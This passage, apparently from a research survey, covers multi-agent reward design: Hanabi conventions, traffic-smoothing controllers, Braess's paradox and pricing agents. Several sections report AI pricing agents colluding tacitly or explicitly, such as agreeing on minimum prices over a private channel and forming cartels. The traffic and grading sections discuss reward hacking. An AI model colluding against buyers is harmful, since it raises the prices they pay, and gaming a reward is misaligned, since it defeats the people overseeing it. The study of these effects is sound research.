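Zhang and colleagues traced much of this to the training formula, which divided each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation reach the same correct answer, each turn of the shorter one can receive three times as much reinforcement. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. When the researchers also gave credit for influential steps and useful restarts, accuracy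 rose to 78.4 percent.

### Mixing own and team reward

Designers can also let each agent keep part of what it earns. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tried this in social dilemmas, where an agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. In their Commons Harvest game, seven agents pick apples. Apples regrow faster when more are left in the patch, and an emptied patch never recovers. Each agent received

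*sR* + (1 − *s*)*M*,

where *R* is its own reward, *M* is the average reward of the other agents and *s* is the share it keeps. An agent with *s* = 1 is selfish. With seven agents, *s* = 1/7, or about 0.14, gives everyone the same team reward.

Willis and colleagues began with selfish agents, which quickly stripped the patches, and lowered *s* in stages. They did the same in Clean Up, where the apples stop growing unless some agents leave them to clean a river. The table gives the group's average total reward around the point where cooperation took hold.

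| Share kept (*s*) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

Cooperation did not require a full team reward. At *s* = 0.29, an agent still values an apple it picks 2.5 times as much as one picked by another agent. The small declines further down the table may be due to chance, since there were only five runs. But partial sharing also did better than a full team reward in both games in separate runs that started from agents trained alone. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when some of their reward depends directly on their own actions.

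In Clean Up, sharing rewards led one agent to clean full-time, picking no apples and relying on its share of the others' harvest. In a third game, sharing slightly lowered the total reward. Selfish agents in that game already had good reason to cooperate, because eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone made more of them grow.

The seven agents in Commons Harvest never did as well as one agent playing alone. Under a full team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested, but the agents did not find this arrangement.

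### Hanabi and private conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint token to point out all of another player's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meaning.

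Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents with the leading method of the time, varying only the random starting point and the design of the network. The agents scored an average of 23.97 with the partners they had trained with (self-play), but only 2.52 with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

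When two conventions work equally well as long as both partners use the same one, a team reward gives no reason to prefer either. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point, or 0.9 if it is the one lever worth less. A team that trains together settles on one of the nine better levers. Partners from two separately trained teams would match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but training for the highest team score teaches them to avoid it.

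### What other-play recovered

Other-play changes the training so that arbitrary conventions stop working. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂), the expected score when the partners use strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂. Other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over every relabelling *φ* that leaves the game unchanged, which in Hanabi means swaps of colours. In each training game, the program gives each player its own random renaming of the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue, and a code in which red means "discard" fails.

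Other-play agents can still use conventions based on card numbers, because the numbers keep their order. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an other-play agent that hints at the number of a playable card. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, a hint of "3" means the partner should play it.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
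|---|---|---|
| Original method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play alone closed about 60 percent of the gap with almost no loss in self-play performance. Card prediction, an extra training task in which agents predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, also helped. Using both closed about 90 percent of the gap.

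Some private codes remained. For example, one other-play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours can't disrupt this code because it treats all colours alike. Agents with more complex networks developed more varied strategies and did worse in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play, with partners trained in the same way from different random starting points, so a high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

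Agents that avoid conventions altogether do worse with familiar partners but better with strangers. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), three-player teams trained with other-play scored 23.98 with familiar partners (self-play) and 17.36 with strangers (cross-play). Agents designed to use no conventions scored 20.52 and 20.41, respectively.

Other-play also requires designers to know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* by rewarding agents for varying their choices during training. After training, each agent takes its most probable action. They prove that, for a simplified form of training, a large enough reward for variety leads every run to the same strategy. In Hanabi, the method beat all earlier specialised methods in cross-play.

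It works less well in other games. Forkel and colleagues found that in Yokai, another cooperative card game, a bonus large enough to make agents from all runs compatible with each other also made them play extremely poorly. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that in a card-alignment game the gap between self-play and cross-play persisted at every bonus tested.

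Developers who agree on a training method may not need to agree on its details. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared 11 implementations of one method, other-play, in the game Yokai. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The result suggests that agents can coordinate without communication if their designers have agreed on a method beforehand, but it comes from only one game, and the researchers had already discarded 11 implementations that played badly even with familiar partners.

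### Language models as teammates

Conventions that language models have learned from text can help or mislead them in these games. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must identify it. The first player can switch on a light as a signal, with no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and reveal the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses it 10, so revealing the animal guarantees 5. If the second player acts on the light, signalling has a higher average score only when the players have more than a 75 percent chance of reading the light the same way.

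Google's Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but it signalled anyway. Mixed pairs scored well below 5. Two smaller models usually chose the safe option.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. GPT-5.2 then revealed the animal about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models did not consistently improve, and GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same written principles for coordinating, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points. Like other-play, this required agreement on the principles in advance.

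Other experiments are more encouraging. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models in games where one option may stand out to everyone. The models often matched or outperformed humans, but failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model often coordinated better than a Nash equilibrium baseline, especially when they had to make the same choice. Larger teams were much less reliable. A game with an obvious answer is easier than Hayler's, where two answers seem equally natural.

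Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while specialised agents score above 23 with familiar partners and experienced humans score about 18 to 23. When Ramesh and colleagues put one stronger model into teams of a weaker one, the mixed teams scored between the two models' own results, without the collapse seen in Hu's original agents. This comparison covers only one pair of models, both now old, but it suggests that general-purpose models with modest scores can be easier to combine than specialists.

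### What a high team score can hide

In Hanabi, the final score is the goal, but a score earned with familiar partners is only a proxy for the ability to cooperate. Hu's four training methods produced nearly identical self-play scores but very different cross-play scores, so a developer who looked only at self-play could not have told which agents would fail with a new partner.

Outside games, the team score may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns about teams whose work is graded by a language model from the same family as the team's own models. The team and the grader can drift together until the reward carries no useful information. Better teamwork would not correct this, as with the group that maximised clicks.

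## Traffic: cars trained on a common reward and route planners with the same aim

Traffic is a harder test of the hopeful claim than a team game, because most people on the road are not part of the team. Two driving aids show how much that can matter. One adjusts a car's speed to smooth out traffic jams, and its developers trained it on a reward that includes other drivers' fuel use. The other, the route planner, looks for its own user's fastest trip.

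### How one car can calm a jam

On a crowded road, a jam can form without an accident or a narrower stretch of road. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows until a car stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards along the road. Engineers call this a stop-and-go wave. It wastes fuel because every car that passes through it brakes and speeds up again.

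A single car can weaken the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. It lets a gap open when the car in front speeds up, then uses up that gap instead of braking when the car in front slows down. It covers the same distance in the same time, and the drivers behind have less to react to.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to behave as they would in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened ahead. Waves appeared within three minutes in all three runs. The researchers then changed how only one car drove. The table compares traffic when the waves first appeared with the best period after the change.

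| What set the car's speed | Speed variation (standard deviation) | Fuel use | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a target speed from an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained human with a target speed from an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Program that estimated its own target speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

These figures come from one run of each method, and the largest saving is probably too high. In that run, the cars used 24.6 litres per 100 kilometres when the waves first appeared and 14.1 at the lowest point while the program was running. After the researchers switched the program off, fuel use rose only to 17.4 litres, which makes the saving 19 percent compared with that period. The run with the trained human gives clearer evidence, because fuel use fell from 21.8 to 17.0 litres while he smoothed the traffic and returned to 21.6 when he stopped.

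The target speed also has to be right. The first program worked best at 7.5 metres per second. When the researchers raised its target to 8 metres per second, the target was faster than the surrounding traffic, so the car had to brake and the wave came back.

The experiment shows how damping works, but it doesn't test coordination between AI systems. Only one car was smoothing traffic, and its programs followed hand-written rules instead of learning from a reward.

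### Training cars for Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project put about 100 partly automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The automation controlled the cars' speed but not their steering. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment as the largest test of automated cars for smoothing traffic up to 2023.

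Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the reward for a controller they developed for this highway. At each moment, the car received

−0.06*E* − 0.02*a*² − 0.6*G* − 0.005*T*,

where *E* is the average energy use of the car and the 24 cars behind it, and *a* is the car's acceleration in metres per second squared. *G* is 1 if the gap to the car in front is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. *T* is the time in seconds the car would take to cover that gap, and it counts only when the gap is more than 10 metres and the car is moving faster than 1 metre per second.

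The car's own energy use makes up only one twenty-fifth of *E*, so the reward depends mostly on how much fuel other drivers use. The last two terms guard against reward hacking. A car parked on the highway would use little energy and never accelerate, so Lichtlé and colleagues penalised unreasonable gaps. The penalty for leaving the permitted range is 0.6, compared with 0.18 for the hardest braking the controller can choose (3 metres per second squared).

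The team trained one controlled car at a time in a simulator. The car drove behind a vehicle that replayed a real drive on Interstate 24 and ahead of 24 simulated human drivers. Unlike the Fetch agents in the previous section, which learned together, this controller never encountered another controlled car in training. Copies of it have the same kind of reward but not a single shared score, because each copy's reward depends on the cars behind it.

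Each car sensed its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It also received suggested speeds for its current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre ahead. A central program calculated the suggested speeds from traffic data about three minutes old.

The cars sent one another no messages, but the central program linked them indirectly. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cars' observations went to a central database, which the program used for later speed suggestions. One car's position in a jam could therefore influence another car's speed. This weakens the highway test as an example of coordination without communication. However, Lichtlé and colleagues found in simulation that their controller still worked without the information about traffic ahead.

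In their simulations, controlling 4 percent of cars cut fuel use by more than 15 percent on drives with many waves. In a line of 200 cars with eight controlled ones, speeds became smoother after each controlled car. But fewer cars got through because the controlled cars left larger gaps. The reward has no term for how many cars get through, so it mostly ignores the delay to drivers held up behind a gap. When the researchers let simulated drivers change lanes and fill the gaps, more cars got through but the smoothing was weaker.

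### What the highway test can and cannot establish

Hayat and colleagues used roadside cameras to measure how one car in the test affected the traffic around it on the morning of 16 November. The variance of speed was 50 percent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and the oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind it.

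The effect on the highway was much smaller than on the ring. Stern and colleagues reported standard deviation, which fell by 50 to 81 percent in the ring experiments. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the highway's 50 percent fall in variance is only a 29 percent fall in standard deviation. The highway car also used a controller that its designers derived from a mathematical model of traffic, so its result is not direct evidence about the trained reward.

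*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) lists a field result from Jang's team in which the trained controllers cut carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 12 to 16 percent. The estimate comes from an energy model, and the paper's comparison treats a cut in carbon dioxide as equivalent to a cut in fuel.

A sceptic could reply that savings of this size are hard to separate from ordinary variation. Traffic on this stretch of Interstate 24, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, varies by day and by hour. A wave might also have been fading when a controlled car reached it, and then the traffic behind would have been smoother anyway. The fleet ran several controllers, which makes it harder to credit any improvement to one of them.

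Ji and colleagues' analysis gives some idea of what savings are plausible. They used nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same highway to reconstruct typical drives. For each one, they calculated a smoother drive that had the same start, finish and travel time and never fell more than a tenth of a mile behind the original. This smoothing would cut passenger cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8 to 14.1 percent on average, depending on the lane. The possible saving for trucks was about twice as large.

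A fleet making up a few percent of traffic is unlikely to have matched that, since the calculation smooths each drive using complete information about how the traffic would move next. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different energy models and different days. Ji's calculation also holds travel time fixed, whereas preventing a wave might shorten the trip. Even so, 12 to 16 percent looks more like a good result under favourable conditions than a saving to expect every day.

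Another obstacle is that some methods need a gap of up to 320 metres to absorb a wave, as Ji and colleagues note. In earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into such gaps and impatient drivers behind followed too closely. Ji and colleagues also point out that waves on the ring were about ten times as dense as on a real highway, so the ring is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

The sceptic's objection therefore casts doubt on any precise figure for the fleet, but not on the mechanism. On the ring, traffic changed when the researchers turned the smoothing on and off, and ordinary variation is unlikely to have coincided with the switching. Researchers could settle the question on a highway by turning the smoothing on and off across a whole fleet at random times over many weeks.

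The highway cars may not have worked together at all. Hayat and colleagues expected 1 to 3 percent of the traffic to be automated. If one car in 50 is controlled and each car in dense traffic takes up 20 metres of lane, the controlled cars are about a kilometre apart in each lane. An effect that fades after 600 metres would not reach the next controlled car. The fleet's benefit would then be the sum of separate local effects, which requires a suitable reward but very little coordination.

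### When every driver takes the fastest route

A route planner reduces its user's travel time, but if many planners do this at once, everyone's trip can take longer. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described how this can happen, in an example now known as Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 use each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

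Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes even if everyone uses it, so reaching B through A is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from Start to B. For the same reason, going from A to End through B is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from A to End. Every driver therefore goes from Start to A, across the link to B and on to End, and every trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to one of the old routes would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

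The drivers have reached a Nash equilibrium in which all of them are worse off than before the link opened. The link does harm only when there are more than 3,000 drivers. With 1,000, it would cut each trip from 50 minutes to 20.

Navigation apps can produce the same effect without a new road. Suppose the link has always existed, but only drivers with a route planner know about it, and the others split evenly between the two old routes.

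| Drivers with a planner | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

Average travel time improves slightly when a few drivers have planners, but worsens when more than 25 percent do. Drivers with a planner are still always faster than those without one, so each driver has a reason to install it. A company that compared its users with everyone else would find that its product saved time at every level of adoption, even as trips became longer for all.

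### Evidence on navigation apps

Real cities are less extreme than this. Researchers measure the loss with the "price of anarchy", the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes divided by the lowest possible total. It is about 1.24 in Braess's network with the link open. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it can't exceed 4/3 in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic.

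Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data on the daily trips of thousands of students in Singapore to estimate the ratio at between 1.11 and 1.22. A loss of 11 to 22 percent is modest, although it would add up to a great deal of time across a city. The estimate covers route choice in general and does not isolate the effect of navigation apps.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) describes simulations in which the share of vehicles following a navigation service rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The routes suggested by Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom were 68 to 97 percent alike, but only 52 to 63 percent like the fastest routes the traffic simulator calculated. Separate companies evidently direct drivers onto many of the same roads without agreeing to. A common aim would explain this,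 but so would similar maps and traffic data.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) summarises earlier mathematical models in which only some drivers had an app. Those models linked widespread app use to less efficient traffic across the network. In the paper's own model, recommendations based on live traffic can also cause queues at the entrance to a network, leaving some cars stuck where they started.

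None of these works compares a real city with and without navigation apps, so the harm is better established in theory than in practice. Apps also have benefits that Braess's example leaves out, such as guiding drivers around an accident. Their effect on the average trip time in a given city probably depends on how many people use them and how close the city's roads are to capacity.

### Whose costs the reward includes

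The two driving aids differ in how they treat effects on other drivers, or externalities. Suppose everyone in Braess's network is using the link, and one driver takes the 45-minute road from A instead of crossing to B. That driver loses 5 minutes, while the other 3,999 save about 40 minutes in total. A planner that minimises its own user's time counts only the 5-minute loss, so it never recommends the change. Lichtlé's controller, by contrast, would be penalised for fuel wasted by the 24 drivers behind it.

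The tasks in this comparison differ as well as the rewards, so it is not a controlled experiment. Driving smoothly also saves the controlled car's own fuel, so the car might have learned similar behaviour from a reward based only on its own energy use. None of these studies trained the same cars on both rewards. In Braess's network, what is best for one driver conflicts with what is best for the group, so counting other drivers' travel times matters much more.

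A planner that minimised total travel time would send 500 of the 4,000 drivers across the link and divide the rest between the old routes. The average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. However, the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5. Any of those 3,500 could save about 22 minutes by ignoring the advice and taking the link, so a company that gave this advice would probably lose users to a competitor that didn't.

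A road toll avoids this problem because it applies whichever planner a driver uses. If each of the two congested roads carried a toll that drivers valued at 22.5 minutes, all three routes would take the equivalent of 90 minutes in travel time and tolls when 500 drivers used the link. Nobody would gain by switching, so planners that minimized only their own users' time and tolls could keep traffic in the best pattern. To set the toll, the city would need to know how traffic affects travel times, and drivers who value their time differently would respond differently.

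## Pricing agents in simulated markets

Sellers who each pursue profit can all gain at their buyers' expense if they set prices repeatedly and can see what the others charged. This differs from traffic, where drivers who all take the fastest route can lengthen everyone's trip, including their own.

### Why a high price can last without an agreement

Suppose *n* sellers offer identical goods, every buyer picks the cheapest, and sellers with equal prices share the buyers equally. If they all charge the price a monopolist would choose, they make a total profit of *M* per round, and each earns *M*/*n*. A seller that cuts its price by a cent takes every buyer and earns almost *M*. If its rivals respond by selling at cost from then on, it can do this only once.

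Whether the cut pays depends on patience. Let *δ* be the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's, with the round after that weighted *δ*², and so on. Keeping the high price is then worth

(*M*/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *M*/[*n*(1 − *δ*)],

which is at least *M* when *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. It rises because each seller in a larger group has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others.

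When products differ, a seller that a rival undercuts keeps some of its customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a more general threshold,

(*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*),

where *D* is the profit from a one-round price cut, *C* is the profit at the high price and *N* is the profit after competition returns. In the market of four sellers that Lee simulated, *C* is 0.201 and *N* is 0.082. The best available cut, to about 1.60, earns 0.355, so the threshold is 0.56.

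The threat works only if rivals notice the cut. If they notice with probability *ρ*, the threshold for two sellers of identical goods in the same model is 1/(1 + *ρ*). That is 0.5 if they always notice and 0.91 if they notice one cut in ten.

A low price can last too. If every rival sells at cost, a seller gains nothing by charging more, however patient it is.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

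Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with one number for each combination of last round's prices and a price it could charge now. The number *Q* estimates the profit that will follow, with later rounds counting for less. After each round, the program replaces the number it has just used with

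(1 − *α*)*Q* + *α*(*π* + *δQ′*),

where *π* is the profit it has just earned, *Q′* is the highest number available in the new situation, and *α* sets how fast it learns. If *Q* and *Q′* are both 2.00, the profit is 0.30, *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95, the new number is 2.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest number. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, but it does this less and less often.

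Pairs of these programs came to charge supracompetitive prices without communicating. To measure how far such sellers get, researchers use a profit index,

(average profit − equilibrium profit)/(monopoly profit − equilibrium profit).

The profit index is 0 when sellers earn what they would in the one-round Nash equilibrium and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly. As Lee recounts, Calvano and colleagues also found that the programs punished a price cut and then returned to the high price. The theory of repeated games requires this behaviour.

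Other economists objected that the high prices might come from poor exploration. A program that stops trying random prices too early may never learn how much it could gain by undercutting its rival. If the rival has the same gap, both keep their prices high because neither has learned that undercutting would be profitable, not because they are deterring each other.

The punishments are the best evidence against this objection. A seller that was merely stuck at a high price would have no reason to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price and later raising it again. However, the punishments don't show that the programs would still have reached high prices if they had explored more.

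Bichler and colleagues provide some evidence for the objection. They paired seven other learning methods in every combination, with theory-based exploration schedules, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every buyer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB had reached competitive prices, as had 5 of the 7 that included it. The study tests Calvano's result only indirectly, because it left out Q-learning and used a more competitive market.

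Even if poor exploration is the cause, buyers pay the high price while the programs learn. In Bichler's markets, pairs of methods that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices. If each round lasted a minute, that would take more than a year.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the Q-learning programs with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Two sellers competed for 300 rounds in the market Calvano had used. Each received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent rounds, and the short plans and insights it had written earlier. The prompt did not mention coordination, but the agents soon set prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the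 agents often wrote in their plans that they were concerned about starting a price war.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with nine models in two-seller markets and eight in three-seller markets. All the sellers in a market used the same model. With two sellers, the profit index was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With three sellers, it fell to 0.36, 0.27 and 0.19, respectively. Most of the smaller open models did worse than the equilibrium in both markets; two sellers using Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had an index of −2.2.

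Lee and Park also compared two prompts, one of which added that a lower price might increase sales. With three sellers, the index was lower with this sentence for GPT-5 (0.16 instead of 0.38) and higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.35 instead of 0.02). They ran each prompt only three times, and neither difference was statistically significant. Wording clearly mattered for Fish's agents, but these results are too noisy to show how it affects newer models.

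Anthropic also gave the agents a private channel in one version of its August 2026 test, which had three to eight sellers. The agents began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic describes both this and the price matching that occurred without the private channel as collusion. The evidence is stronger for the case with the channel, because the agents' messages show what they intended. Matching prices alone do not establish that buyers paid too much, since sellers with the same cost would also charge the same price under intense competition. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the sellers' wholesale cost of 10.

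*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* tested a search for more profitable prompts in simulated markets with two language-model sellers. After each set of simulations, another language model read the records and revised the sellers' instructions. After three revisions, coordination was more orderly, with each seller's profit closer to its share of the monopoly profit, but total profit did not change significantly.

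Both sellers in that experiment received the same revised prompt, so it could serve as a prior agreement, much like the common principles that helped strangers coordinate in team games. Competing firms might also end up with the same instructions if they bought the same pricing tool. The experiment does not show that firms optimising their prompts separately would arrive at compatible instructions.

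Training can also affect whether agents form cartels. Vending-Bench Arena is a simulated contest between vending businesses whose agents could talk to each other. Anthropic has reported that cartel behaviour in the contest disappeared when certain training was removed, which suggests that a profit goal alone did not produce the cartels. The result is weaker evidence about tacit coordination, because the agents could make explicit deals.

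### How differences between sellers affect prices

Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model, goal and information. Real competitors differ, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examined which differences bring prices down. Its main experiments used a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each comparison. Patient agents had a discount factor (*δ*) of 0.95, and impatient ones had 0. In the two-seller market, the equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

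| The two sellers | Average price | Above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One on a smaller model (14B) | 1.78 | 21% |
| One a Q-learning program, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One a Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

The last two rows give the lower of the two sellers' final prices, because these pairs never settled. The language model tried to hold a steady price to get its rival to cooperate, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices. By contrast, a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

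When an agent could not see its rival's prices, it kept its own price at about 1.60 and did not respond when the rival tried charging more. The rival then settled at 1.55 and took more of the customers. This agrees with the theory that secrecy weakens coordination, although the uninformed agent held its price because it could not tell that its rival was offering to raise prices, not because it was trying to cheat.

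These differences protected buyers much less when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average. Making one seller impatient lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding prices from one seller lowered it to 2.09, both still above the monopoly price of 1.92. "Fragile" therefore describes the smaller model's high prices but not GPT-5-mini's. The incentive itself had a large effect, since two impatient GPT-5-mini sellers charged only 1.05, just above their cost of 1.00.

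The mixed pairs also show that the theory does not fully describe these agents. A seller with a *δ* of 0 should undercut its rival no matter what the rival threatens to do later, so one impatient seller should be enough to restore competition. Prices fell, as the theory suggests, but they stayed above the equilibrium with both models.

### How the number of sellers affects prices

The study also varied the number of patient sellers from two to five. It compared every price with 1.47, the equilibrium for two sellers, although the equilibrium falls as sellers join. The table instead uses the correct equilibrium for each market, calculated from the study's demand formula.

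| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

The study reports increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent for three, four and five sellers, and concludes that coordination fails with five. When the increase is measured correctly, five sellers still charged at least 15 percent more than the equilibrium price. The 15 percent is based on the lowest price in the final round, so the average was probably higher. Coordination did get harder as the group grew. Four sellers took 542 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two, and five never settled.

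Three sellers reached the monopoly price of 2.00. They may have found it by responding to profits, but several agents could also easily choose 2.00 without calculation because it is a round number.

### Markets with more than one company's models

Lee tested markets that mixed models from four companies. The sellers ran on each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The table shows eight of the combinations, with results averaged over the last 50 rounds. Lee measured how well buyers did by their surplus, the value they get from a purchase beyond what they pay. The buyers' index is 0 at the monopoly price of 2.05 and 1 at the equilibrium price of 1.33.

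| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

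Mixing models did not reliably help buyers. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. The most profitable combination was Gemini and Claude. Adding Gemini to a market of DeepSeek sellers raised prices, while adding Claude made little difference.

Lee attributes this pattern to the sellers' opening prices and to when they stop changing them. Gemini's opening price of 3.00 is higher than any other model's average. Sellers usually cut their prices during the first 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude rarely change theirs. Markets that include Gemini therefore tend to settle at higher prices. The evidence for particular mixtures is weak, because none of the seven effects remained significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The best-supported effect is the lower profits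 in the market with one of each model, which appeared in both batches of runs and remained significant on a second test after correction.

In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. This small discount gave each DeepSeek seller a profit advantage over Gemini equal to about 28 percent of the gap between equilibrium and monopoly profit.

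### Are the sellers deterring one another?

In the standard theory, sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a price cut. Lee's sellers rarely retaliated once the market had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. A seller could probably have undercut them at little risk.

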